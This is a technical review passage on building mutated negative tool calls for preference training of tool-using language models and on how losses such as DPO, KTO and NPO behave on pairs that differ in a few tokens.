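The remaining two declarations in the description are whether the tool is *idempotent* and what its *footprint* is. A tool is idempotent if calling it twice with the same arguments has the same result as calling it once. Moving an event to Tuesday is idempotent, but sending an email is not. A tool's footprint is the data it reads and writes. For example, `update_event` reads and writes the one event named in its arguments, while `find_events` may read any event.

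A program called the *replay verifier* uses these declarations to check an agent's work. It resets the simulated office to its starting state, reruns the recorded calls and looks for three violations: a destructive call without prior confirmation, a repeated write that isn't idempotent, and a write to data the agent hasn't read. The check needs no human labels or model judge.

An agent can follow all three of these rules and still get the date wrong, for example by reading the calendar and then moving a meeting to Wednesday instead of Tuesday. The verifier catches this mistake because each task also specifies what must be true at the end, such as a meeting on Tuesday. It fails the agent if that condition doesn't hold, if the final answer lacks a required fact, or if anything outside the task has changed. A generator creates the request, these conditions and a reference solution together,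 so nobody has to infer the user's intent afterwards.

The two approaches therefore mark different errors:

| Error | RISE's critical parameters | EffectWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a meeting to the wrong day | Mark the day | The final state is wrong |
| Moving the wrong meeting, with an ID from a search | Do not mark the ID | The final state is wrong |
| Deleting the right meeting without asking | Mark no error, since every value is right | Breaks the confirmation rule |
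| Sending the same email twice | Mark no error | Breaks the rule on repeated writes |

EffectWorld covers more kinds of error than RISE but far fewer situations. Its training tasks use 18 office tools and nine kinds of request, with wording from templates. Applying the same checks to a real hotel service would require a resettable copy of the service and a generator that produces each task with its correct outcome. RISE needs only the schema and a working server, so it could include 728 tools. EffectWorld's scripted user also confirms any proposal it recognizes, even one to delete the wrong event, and the verifier then treats the deletion as confirmed.

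Declared effects could still be useful alongside RISE's labels, because they show which wrong values would do the most damage. *EVA-Bench* gives an invented value the worst rating if it reaches a tool that changes data, even when the call succeeds, and a milder one if it causes a harmless failure in a read-only tool. A developer could likewise make more mutations of the date in a booking than of the date in a search. The Model Context Protocol already lets servers label tools as read-only, destructive or idempotent, although Kovalenko and Redchych point out that it treats these labels as advisory.

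## Generating, filtering and sampling the mutated calls

Only three fields of the hotel call contain details of the request, but RISE's method can turn the call into more than 300 wrong ones. Which ones are used for training matters, because a model trained mostly on calls with every field wrong learns little about small errors, such as a date that is one day off.

### Changing a value

RISE builds a pool of options for every critical parameter. GPT-4o writes wrong values of five types, and a sixth type combines changes across fields. The middle column gives Xiong and colleagues' own examples:

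| Type of change | Example from RISE | On the hotel call |
|---|---|---|
| Broader or narrower term | "iPhone" to "phone" | "Oslo" to "Norway" |
| Another item of the same kind | "flight" to "train" | 19 January to 20 January |
| Unrelated term | "smartphone" to "banana" | "Oslo" to "banana" |
| Opposite | "cheapest" to "most expensive" | `price_asc` to `price_desc` |
| Similar-looking term | "audiobook" to "book review" | "Oslo" to "Osaka" |
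| Combination | Any mixture of the above | Bergen on 20 January |

The pool also includes the original value, so that a combination can leave a field alone, and a marker that deletes the parameter.

These types work better for words than for dates. A date has no opposite, and the broader term for 19 January 2027 is January 2027, which the hotel service would reject because it requires a specific day. A date one day off belongs in the second row, but that row includes no instruction for GPT-4o to prefer the next day to a date in August.

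Some of the options also break the schema, despite RISE's rule on data type and part of speech. The schema accepts only three sort orders, so a replacement can be text and still be invalid. One of the three is the correct value, which leaves two usable wrong values instead of five. Deleting the city or the date always breaks the schema because both are required.

Wrong values can also come from other correct calls. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) damaged a set of tool calls to test whether language models could repair it. One operation replaces a value with another of the same type from the same parameter elsewhere in the data, such as "Oslo" with "Bergen". The borrowed values are correct in other calls, so they leave few traces of editing. However, a date drawn at random from other calls will rarely be close to the right one.

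### Breaking the form

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, start from a list of mistakes. Their procedure, HiTEC, has eight general errors, which they chose from experience with models that use tools:

| General error | On the hotel call |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool name | `find_hotels`, which is not in the schema |
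| Wrong number of tools | The same search twice |
| Missing required parameter | No `city` |
| Invalid parameter type | `page="one"` |
| Empty parameter value | `city=""` |
| Redundant parameter | `page=1`, since the user mentioned no page |
| Invalid output format | The key "Parameter" where the program expects "arguments" |
| Redundant information | A sentence of explanation before the call |

The list has no entry for a plausible wrong value, such as 20 January.

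The entry on redundant parameters also conflicts with RISE. HiTEC's template treats a parameter as an error if the request does not need it, so it would mark the correct hotel call as wrong because of `page=1`. RISE deliberately generates some correct calls with every parameter filled in. A developer who mixed data from the two would train the model to prefer such calls in some pairs and avoid them in others.

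The general errors don't specify which field to break or how, so HiTEC adds a checklist of errors for each tool. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct uses the tool's description to write, for each error, a sample request, a faulty call, an error message and a note on how to correct the call. For the hotel search, one entry might contain a request for Oslo on 19 January, a call without the date, and the message "The 'date' parameter is required".

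The same model then receives a checklist, a real request and its correct call, and introduces one of the errors into the call. The instructions forbid inventing parameters. The checklist template covers six of the eight general errors, leaving out the wrong tool name and the wrong number of tools, so most of these negatives probably concern form.

One of Cui and colleagues' examples shows that a small change to the text can still be an obvious mistake. The user asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list, which takes two tools. The wrong answer differs from the right one only by an extra `n=4` in the call to the area tool. That parameter belongs to the other tool, so a schema check would catch the error.

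Cui and colleagues also trained models on negatives made with the general errors alone. The scores below are for tool names and parameters together, on two benchmarks. They are F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both wrong and missing answers:

| Qwen2.5 model | Tool-Alpaca, general errors only | Tool-Alpaca, with tool checklists | Seal-Tools, general errors only | Seal-Tools, with tool checklists |
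|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.97 | 52.26 | 68.99 | 89.75 |
| 3B | 51.61 | 56.08 | 82.60 | 89.51 |
| 7B | 58.40 | 59.19 | 86.66 | 89.29 |

The tool checklists helped the smallest of these models by more than 20 points on both benchmarks, and the largest by less than three. Larger models may already avoid most of these mistakes. The comparison is between two kinds of negatives, so it doesn't measure what either adds to training on correct calls.

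### Changing the tool or the whole turn

A developer can create a wrong but plausible call by replacing the correct tool with the most similar one available. Yuan and colleagues find that tool by comparing the tools' names and descriptions. For example, the hostel search would replace the hotel search.

Kovalenko and Redchych go beyond single calls. Their pairs share a conversation up to some point and then continue with a good or a bad turn, which may be a call, a question or an answer. Thirteen rules replace a correct turn with a particular mistake. The rules apply to office tools, but they carry over to a hotel agent that can also book and cancel rooms:

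| Rule | Good turn | Bad turn |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Search hotels | Search hostels |
| Invented tool | Search hotels | Call a tool that does not exist |
| Missing argument | Include the city | Leave it out |
| Wrong value | 19 January | 20 January |
| Wrong type | `page=1` | `page="one"` |
| Unnecessary call | Reply to "thanks" | Search again |
| Missing call | Search hotels | Name a hotel without searching |
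| Premature answer | Make the booking | Tell the user it is done |
| Guessed information | Ask for the missing date | Search for tonight |
| Unannounced reference | Wait for the search result | Refer to a result that has not arrived, in a setting that does not allow it |
| Unconfirmed action | Ask before booking and paying | Book and pay |
| Repeated action | Report the booking | Book the same room again |
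| Change without reading | Look up the booking | Cancel a booking by a guessed number |

The first five rules change a tool or an argument, as RISE and HiTEC do. The others mostly concern what the agent should do next, which can't be expressed by changing a single value.

A separate set of pairs comes from a program that works in the opposite direction. It starts with a sequence of calls that reaches the goal wastefully, and improves it in five passes:

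- **Constant folding** removes a computation whose result is already known, such as resolving a date that the user gave in full.
- **Redundant-read elimination** removes a repeated search if nothing has changed since the first.
- **Dead-call elimination** removes a call whose result the agent never uses, such as opening a hotel's details for no reason.
- **Batching** replaces several calls with one, for example when a tool can fetch the details of five hotels at once.
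- **Scheduling** moves calls that do not depend on each other into the same turn.

In each pair, the wasteful turn is the negative example and the improved turn is the preferred one. The scheduling pass produced no pairs because every turn it merged already counted under another pass.

The program replays each shortened sequence and accepts it only if the simulated office ends in the same state without new tool errors. It never removes a call that changes data, although it may merge several such calls into one. On the test tasks, the wasteful plans averaged 4.52 calls and the best plans 2.11, and the program always matched the best plan's number of calls. The replay proves that the extra calls were unnecessary, but these negatives show waste rather than intent deviation, because a user who gets the right hotels after two identical searches still gets what they asked for.

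### Keeping the call and changing the request

Yuan and colleagues also make a correct call wrong by replacing the user's request and leaving the call unchanged. The new request comes from an example whose first call uses the same function. "Find the cheapest hotels in Oslo for 19 January" might become "Show me the best-rated hotels in Bergen for 3 February", while the call still searches for hotels in Oslo. The call satisfies the schema and uses the right tool, so only a comparison with the request reveals the error.

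Yuan and colleagues applied this swap 4,263 times and, together with six other operations, damaged 16,877 of 40,001 examples. A small model trained on a random sample of the damaged set scored 70.45% on new requests, compared with 81.65% for one trained on a checked selection from the undamaged set.

They used the swapped examples as faulty data to repair, but a swap could also supply preference pairs. For the Bergen request, the better continuation would be its own correct call and the worse one would be the Oslo call. Both calls are right for some request, so neither has traces of editing. However, two hotel requests usually differ in city, date and sort order, so a developer who wanted near misses would have to search the data for requests whose calls differ in one field, or write such requests.

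### Training a model to make the mistakes

In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate the negatives. Their "tools" are written reasoning steps rather than external functions. A model works through these steps, such as checking what an image shows, before it decides how to answer safely.

Gemini 3.0 Pro first made 3,000 faulty sequences from correct ones. Each contained one of five mistakes, chosen at random:

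- leaving out a necessary step
- choosing an unsuitable step
- doing something other than what the step's name promises
- inventing facts
- breaking the logical connection between steps

These 3,000 examples served only to fine-tune a model with 3 billion parameters, which then wrote the rejected sequences for 18,654 preference pairs.

The fine-tuned model receives the image and the question but not the correct sequence, so it writes a bad answer from scratch. Xu and colleagues expect these negatives to be challenging for the model being trained. The same approach could produce wrong tool calls without prompting a large model for each one. But a model that isn't given the correct call can't be prompted to change only its date, and it will sometimes write a call that is right.

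### Mutated calls that are still right

RISE's change from "iPhone" to "phone" may not make a call wrong, because a shop's search for "phone" can return the same item. Using "Oslo, Norway" in the hotel search may also be harmless, as may deleting `sort` if the service already sorts by price. A *false negative* is a mutated call labeled "wrong" even though it does what the user asked, and training on it teaches the model to avoid an acceptable call.

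Xiong and colleagues describe no check that a mutated call fails to satisfy the request. If some mutated calls were still valid, their test of critical parameters would not show the harm from training the model to avoid them, because it counts a value as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from capital letters and spaces. For example, if the reference were "Oslo", a model that had learned to avoid "Oslo, Norway" would not score lower.

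The risk that a mutated call is still correct depends on the field. If the user gave an exact date, number of guests or order number, almost any other value is wrong. Changing free text is riskier, and replacing a term with a broader one is riskiest, because the broader category often includes the right item. A developer could therefore mutate dates and numbers with few checks and focus on checking names and descriptions.

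One possible filter runs both calls and discards the mutated one if the results match. This would catch "Oslo, Norway" and the deleted sort order, and RISE already has the servers to do it. Cui and colleagues cite a price of $10 to $25 per 1,000 calls for Bing's search service. At that rate, checking 40 mutated calls per request would cost between 40 cents and a dollar. The filter works less well for bookings, where each test would reserve a room. It can also discard a useful negative. If Oslo has no free rooms on the 19th or the 20th, both searches return an empty list and the wrong date looks harmless.

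A language model could also judge whether the mutated call satisfies the request. This needs no server, and the model would probably accept "Oslo, Norway". But Ma and colleagues found that such judges are more likely to reject correct values when those values don't appear in the text, so a judge could miss some false negatives.

A call to a different tool may also be acceptable. If the user only wants a cheap bed, the hostel search may be as good as the hotel search. Kovalenko and Redchych addressed this problem when they made examples of declining a request. They replaced the tools that came with each request with one to three others on a similar topic, leaving out near-duplicates of the correct tool. They then had the untrained model answer and kept only the cases in which it declined, which were 3,831 of 6,000.

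This filter removes cases where a substitute tool might have worked, but it also removes cases where the model wrongly judged that one could. The second group contains the mistakes that the training should correct. Using a stronger model or comparing results could separate the two groups.

Even when each pair has been checked, a correct label can have bad effects elsewhere. The batching pass labels it a mistake to handle items one at a time when a single call would do. In one experiment, Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model to make all their kinds of bad turn less likely. It succeeded at adding several items to a shopping cart 30% of the time, compared with 96% for the control run. They found that such losses were concentrated in tasks that closely resembled one of the penalized mistakes.

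### How a threshold can remove the hardest negatives

RISE filters its mutations by how large they are. Xiong and colleagues give each combination a complexity score and discard those that score below a threshold, θ. For numbers, the score uses the relative difference between the old and new values. For text, it uses the distance in meaning measured by BERT, an older language model that represents text as lists of numbers. The score also depends on the mutation ratio, presumably the share of fields changed. Xiong and colleagues don't give the weights or the value of θ.

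The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the call is wrong:

| Change | Size | Does the call fail the user? |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" to "Oslo, Norway" | Small | No |
| Day 19 to day 20 | About 5% as a number | Yes |
| Order 48213 to order 48214 | About 0.002% | Yes |
| 2 guests to 3 guests | 50% | Yes |
| "Oslo" to "banana" | Large | Yes, obviously |

A threshold will remove some false negatives, since harmless variants tend to be close to the original. But a threshold high enough to remove "Oslo, Norway" may also remove 20 January, and it would remove the neighbouring order number if the score treated it as an ordinary quantity. If the mutation ratio works as its name suggests, calls with a single wrong field score lower still, so the hardest negatives are removed first. A very low θ might remove few of them, but it would also remove few false negatives.

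### How sampling favours calls that are wrong everywhere

The combinations that remain are usually too many to train on, so RISE takes a sample. It first groups them by which fields have changed. One group contains the calls in which only the date is wrong, another those in which the date and the city are wrong, and so on. Each group *g* then receives a quota:

```
n_g = max(1, floor(N × |C_g| / |S|)) + δ_g
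```

Here *N* is the number of negatives wanted, |*C_g*| is the size of group *g*, |*S*| is the total number of mutants across all groups, and δ_*g* adjusts the quotas so that they add up to *N*. Xiong and colleagues want every pattern of errors to appear in proportion to its frequency, with at least one example of each.

Applied to the hotel call, the formula gives most of the places to calls in which every critical field is wrong. The following numbers are our calculation, not a result from Xiong and colleagues. It reads the bars around the fraction in their formula as rounding down, sets the threshold aside, and gives each of the three critical fields seven options: five substitutions, the original value and deletion. (The sort order really has fewer valid options.) That makes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 calls, or 342 without the correct one. With a budget of 40 negatives, the quotas are:

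| Fields changed | Groups | Mutants per group | Mutants in total | Share of the 40 per group | Quota per group | Total quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 6 | 18 | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 36 | 108 | 4.21 | 4 | 12 |
| Three | 1 | 216 | 216 | 25.26 | 25 | 25 |

The quotas already add up to 40, so they need no adjustment. In 25 of the 40 negatives, the city, date and sort order are all wrong. Only three have a single error, and they are included because of the guaranteed minimum, since a quota of 0.70 would otherwise round down to zero. Of the 342 mutants, 91 lack the city or the date, so a simple schema check would reject them.

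Within each group, RISE sorts the calls by complexity score, divides them into bins of equal size and draws equally from each bin, so that the sample includes both mild and severe changes. This can't work for a group with a quota of one, such as the six calls whose only error is the date. Even if GPT-4o suggested 20 January for every such request, a call with only that error would appear in only about one sample in six.

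More fields make the imbalance worse. Xiong and colleagues' example brewery request has four critical parameters, which gives 2,400 mutants under the same assumptions. Only 24, or 1%, have a single error. With a budget of 40, the quotas before adjustment add up to 43, because the minimum of one and the rounding no longer balance out. The adjustment then has to remove three places, and the formula doesn't specify which groups lose them.

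A model learns little about any one field from a call in which every field is wrong. For example, it can reject `search_hotels(city="banana", date="2027-08-03", sort="price_desc")` in favor of the correct call because of the city alone, without learning anything about the date.

### Sampling for near misses

Xiong and colleagues do not compare different ways of sampling, so the case for near misses rests on reasoning rather than a direct test. If they are what a developer wants, the simplest change is to give every group the same quota, whatever its size. With seven groups and 40 places, each group gets five and five places are left over. Giving three of those to the single-error groups and two to the groups with two errors produces a very different sample:

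| Fields changed | RISE's formula | Nearly equal quotas |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 18 |
| Two | 12 | 17 |
| Three | 25 | 5 |

That uses up all 18 single-error calls, including the deletions. A sample made entirely of single errors would need 13 or 14 wrong values per field, which is easy for cities and dates but impossible for a sort order with only two alternatives.

Kovalenko and Redchych limit the number of pairs for each type of mistake instead. They used at most 400 pairs from each of 17 classes built in their simulated office, for a total of 6,580, and added 1,000 pairs in which the bad turn is a needless refusal. The limit keeps a mistake with many possible versions from crowding out the others.

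The values also need more care than RISE's general types provide. For dates, a developer could list the ways they actually go wrong: the day before or after, the right day in the wrong month, or the right date in the wrong year. Getting the year wrong is a realistic danger when the user leaves it out, as in the hotel request. For a date such as 5 March, the developer could also swap the day and the month.

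The developer can use the model in training to assign a probability to each single-error call and keep the calls with the highest probabilities, much as Chen and colleagues chose hard negatives for their retriever. The check for false negatives has to come first, because a correct call such as the one with "Oslo, Norway" will probably also rank near the top.

Some calls with several errors still belong in the sample, because real mistakes can be linked. If an agent books a two-night stay starting a day late, the arrival and departure dates will both be wrong. RISE combines the options for each field independently, so it would usually produce this pair of errors only by chance. A developer who wants the pair has to shift both dates together.

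## Training objectives for pairs that differ in a few tokens

A *loss* turns each training example into a number, and training changes the model to make that number smaller. Most losses for preference pairs come from work on chat answers, where the better and worse answers usually differ throughout. A correct hotel call and its mutated copy may differ only in the day of the month. When the two are this similar, the loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to produce the correct call.

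### What DPO compares

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss below, and RISE uses it unchanged:

```
L_DPO = − average of log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) )
                                − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )
```

- *x* is the context, here the schema and the user's request.
- *y*⁺ is the correct call and *y*⁻ the mutated one.
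- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole call *y*, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability from the frozen reference model.
- σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive setting, 0.1 in Kovalenko and Redchych's experiments. The smaller it is, the further the model can move from the reference before the training signal fades.

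The loss is averaged over all pairs, and logarithms are natural. Each call gets a score of β log(π/π_ref). Training raises the modelled probability that the correct call beats the mutated one, which is σ(correct call's score − mutated call's score).

Rafailov and colleagues normally sample both answers from the reference model. When they can't, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, so that the data is closer to what it would generate. Mutated calls come from an editing procedure rather than from the reference model, so Xiong and colleagues use the model after SFT as their reference.

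The probability of a call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For the calls with the 19th and the 20th, the difference between the sums has three parts:

```
log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)
  =  0                                            (tokens before the day)
  +  log π(19 | x, start) − log π(20 | x, start)  (the day)
  +  Σₖ [ log π(tₖ | x, start, 19, …)
        − log π(tₖ | x, start, 20, …) ]           (tokens after the day)
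```

The tokens before the day are the same in both sums and have the same context, so their terms cancel exactly, as they do for the reference model. The tokens after the day also match, but their contexts differ, so their terms leave a remainder, which is usually small.

DPO therefore gives no direct training on the tool's name or the city when the date is the first field to change. RISE's results without the SFT stage fit this. DPO alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on critical parameters from 32.38% to 38.64%, while the share of its chosen tools that were correct slipped from 74.82% to 73.22%. For DeepSeek 7B, the first figure rose from 17.45% to 20.85% and the second fell from 18.08% to 13.12%. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B moved in the same directions. (So did Qwen3 8B, but four of its six untrained scores are identical to Llama's, which suggests a copying error.)

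### A lower loss with a less likely right answer

At the start of training the model equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that training then takes the right day from a probability of 0.70 to 0.35 and the wrong day from 0.20 to 0.01. Leaving the later tokens aside:

```
log(0.35/0.70) − log(0.01/0.20) = −0.693 + 2.996 = 2.303
loss = −log σ(0.1 × 2.303) = 0.585
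```

The loss has fallen although the right day is half as likely as before. The combined probability of the remaining days has risen from 0.10 to 0.64. A model that ended at 0.95 for the 19th and 0.027 for the 20th would have the same loss, because in both cases the 19th is 35 times as likely as the 20th. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio, relative to the reference model's ratio.

Lowering the probability of the 20th can also widen the ratio by any amount, whereas raising the 19th from 0.70 to 1 would add only log(1/0.70) = 0.357 to the bracket. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that the loss can keep falling as the rejected answer becomes less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. The training signal also fades slowly. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient, the direction and size of the change to the model, carries a weight that starts at 0.5 and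 shrinks as the gap widens. In this example the weight has only fallen to 0.44.

Training can reduce the loss while the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls. Pal and colleagues described this failure in *Smaug* (2024) for pairs that differ by a few edits, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is common; *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that report it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as on the training pairs.

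### Where the probability goes

A model computes every token's score from one *hidden state*, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each token has its own list of the same length, and its score is the inner product of the two lists (multiply matching entries and add the results). A DPO step that trains the model to prefer the 19th to the 20th moves the hidden state along the difference between the lists for 19 and 20, which changes the scores of other tokens too. The step may therefore fail to make the right day more likely, which could not happen if the model set each token's score separately.

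Take invented lists with two entries: (3, 0) for 18, (3, 1) for 19 and (3, 2) for 20. The difference between 19 and 20 is (0, −1). Moving the hidden state one unit that way leaves the score of 18 alone, lowers 19 by 1 and lowers 20 by 2. The gap between 19 and 20 has grown as intended, but 19 has lost ground to 18. If the other days' scores stay put as well, longer moves give these probabilities:

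| Distance moved | 19 | 20 | 18 | Other days | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.693 |
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.676 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| 2.3 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.554 |

By the last row, the model's most likely answer is the 18th, a day that appears in neither call. Real training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which favours the 19th, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The pattern in the table, a slight rise followed by a long fall, does occur in practice. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots it for preferred answers, while the rejected ones fall throughout, and proves that the preferred answer's probability can drop when the two answers are similar.

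Razin and colleagues produced displacement with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of that probability moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

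Moving probability from "Oslo" to "Oslo, Norway" in a tool call does no harm, but moving it away from the correct date does, because no other date is acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a similar reason for DPO's poor results in mathematics, where few answers are correct. The probability may also spread unevenly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that in a small model it gathered on outputs the model was already confident about. In the hotel call, it could move to the model's second most common mistake.

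Edit distance turned out to be a poor predictor. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs ranked by it, and the ranking didn't indicate how far the preferred answers fell. (Those were pairs of chat answers, so the test says little about texts that differ in one token.) A measure based on hidden states did predict it. If *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the sums of the hidden states over the better and the worse answer, the measure is:

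```
CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²  =  ⟨H⁺, H⁻ − H⁺⟩
```

In Razin and colleagues' experiments, higher hidden-embedding similarity scores went with larger falls in the preferred response's probability. For a call and its mutated copy, the hidden states are identical up to the changed token, so the score depends only on how differently the model represents what follows. Two nearly identical calls score close to zero, while two very different calls of similar length usually score well below zero. Near misses are therefore among the riskier pairs, although Razin and colleagues did not test tool calls.

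### Holding up the correct call

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty inside the bracket whenever the correct answer falls below its reference probability:

```
penalty = λ · max( 0, log( π_ref(y⁺|x) / π(y⁺|x) ) )
```

With λ = 5, the model that ended with a probability of 0.35 on the right day and 0.01 on the wrong one has a loss of 0.753, worse than at the start. The model that ended with 0.95 on the right day still has a loss of 0.585. But *Rethinking DPO* notes that the method keeps DPO's underlying weakness. If the wrong day's probability drops to 0.00001 while the right day's stays at 0.35, the loss is 0.447, which is lower than the 0.585 for the model that got the date right.

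A simpler remedy is to add the SFT loss on the correct answer. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs that were least similar, by a length-adjusted version of their measure, raised refusals further. For mutated calls, though, that filter would tend to discard the near misses the developer deliberately made.

### DPO on mutated calls

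Cui and colleagues ran DPO on their mutated calls and report that the gradient shrank towards zero and that the log-probability of the correct calls fell along with that of the wrong ones.

Their explanation for the shrinking gradient is incomplete. They argue that a call and its near copy have almost the same probability, so the loss provides little training signal. But a gap of zero gives a pair a weight of 0.5, the usual weight at the start of training, and equal probabilities don't imply equal gradients. If the 19th and the 20th each had a probability of 0.45, raising one and lowering the other would still change the model's predictions. A better reason is that the text the two calls share contributes little to the gradient, so a pair with one changed token produces a smaller update than two unrelated answers do. Gradients also shrink when a model has learned its pairs, so this curve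 is hard to interpret on its own.

The fall in the correct calls' probability is better evidence of trouble, because it is displacement measured on this kind of data. Cui and colleagues show the fall in training curves but don't give benchmark scores for the DPO model, so we don't know how many wrong calls it causes. RISE's small gains from DPO after SFT suggest that it can cause few or none. Xiong and colleagues don't report whether the correct calls became less likely.

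### Kahneman-Tversky optimization

Cui and colleagues switched to *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on the psychology of gains and losses. People judge an outcome against a reference point, and a loss weighs more with them than an equal gain. KTO needs no pairs, only calls labelled right or wrong. For a right and a wrong call taken together, the loss is:

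```
L_KTO = λ⁺ · [ 1 − σ( β(r⁺ − z) ) ]  +  λ⁻ · [ 1 − σ( β(z − r⁻) ) ]
```

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the two calls, and λ⁺ and λ⁻ set how much right and wrong calls count. The reference point *z* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model as the average log-ratio over the model's own outputs. Each training step treats *z* as a constant.

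Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90% fewer good examples. They also compared DPO and three other methods with SFT, and found virtually no gain over SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They judged the models on chat answers, but most models trained on mutated calls also have about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

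Cui and colleagues' argument that KTO avoids displacement starts from its gradient, which raises log π(*y*⁺) with weight *a*⁺ and lowers log π(*y*⁻) with weight *a*⁻. Differentiating the loss gives

```
a = λ · β · σ(c) · (1 − σ(c)),   with c = β(r − z)
```

for each call. (Their version prints σ(1 − *c*) for the last factor and omits β.) They then assume that *a*⁺ is larger than *a*⁻ and conclude that training must raise the scores of the correct tokens.

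If the two λ settings are equal, the assumption fails at the first step. The model still equals the reference, so both log-ratios and *z* are zero and the two weights are the same. For a pair taken together, KTO's first step therefore points in the same direction as DPO's. After that, the difference between the weights grows slowly. With β = 0.1, the model that has moved to 0.35 and 0.01 gives the correct call a weight only about 3% larger than the wrong one, if *z* counts just the divergence at the date. With both λ settings at 1, that model's KTO loss is 0.944, almost the same as the 0.943 for the model that reached 0.95.

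A larger weight on the correct call is also not enough by itself. Consider a token that both calls share after the date, such as the start of the sort order. Let *s*⁺ be its probability after the right date and *s*⁻ after the wrong one. In Cui and colleagues' own equation, the upward push on its score is

```
a⁺ · (1 − s⁺)  −  a⁻ · (1 − s⁻)
```

on the premise that a change made in one context carries over to the other. If the token has a probability of 0.98 after the right date and 0.95 after the wrong one, the push is downward unless *a*⁺ is at least 2.5 times *a*⁻. Setting the weights equal gives DPO's case, and shows how it can lower correct tokens that come after the changed field.

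A developer can make the assumption true by choosing a λ⁺ several times larger than λ⁻. The gradients on the calls' shared opening tokens then no longer cancel. The net gradient is proportional to *a*⁺ − *a*⁻ and raises the probability of those tokens, as SFT would. Much of the protection would come from ordinary training on correct calls. Cui and colleagues' KTO models improved on benchmarks, but those results don't test the derivation, and Razin and colleagues leave displacement under KTO as an open question.

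Cui and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model writes its own calls and a reward model scores them. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4.37 on Tool-Alpaca, against 59.19 with KTO. The reward model was accurate on the pairs but gave a high score to an output full of stray code. One likely reason is that the wrong calls in its training pairs were all near misses, such as a date off by one day, so it had no examples of gibberish to learn from.

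### Penalizing the wrong call directly

Two other losses use only the mutated call and leave the correct one to a separate term. *Unlikelihood training*, from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), lowers the probability of chosen tokens. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes its use against repetition, where the unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared, and where training alternates between unlikelihood and ordinary likelihood updates. Kovalenko and Redchych apply it to *S*, the part of the wrong turn that they want to suppress:

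```
L_UL = − (1/|S|) · Σ over t in S of log( 1 − p(y⁻ₜ | x, y⁻ before t) )
```

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is DPO with the preferred answer left out:

```
L_NPO = (2/β) · log( 1 + ( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )^β )
```

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces NPO, a method for making models forget particular training data, such as private information. The obvious method, gradient ascent, reverses SFT on that data. Its gradient stays just as strong after the model has forgotten, and the model soon produces gibberish. NPO multiplies the same gradient by a weight that starts at 1 and falls as the unwanted text becomes less likely than under the reference model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model then collapses exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent, and that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

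At β = 0.1, the weight declines slowly. It is still 0.85 when the probability of the wrong day has dropped from 0.20 to 0.01, and it reaches 0.1 only when the log-probability of the wrong text is about 29 nats below the reference. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

Unlikelihood fades sooner because its push on a token is proportional to the token's current probability. When the 20th has a probability of 0.20, the push on its score is 0.20, the same push that SFT on the correct call already gives it. NPO's push starts at 0.80, one minus the probability. The two losses therefore concentrate on different parts of a longer mistake. Suppose the model begins a call to the hostel search with a probability of 0.05, and each of the next few tokens then has a probability of 0.99. Unlikelihood pushes hardest on those later tokens, while NPO pushes hardest on the initial choice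 to call the search.

Both losses raise the probability of each alternative in proportion to its current probability, without singling out the correct value. If the model's usual mistake is the 18th, penalizing the 20th therefore makes the 18th more likely too.

### Limiting the penalty to the difference

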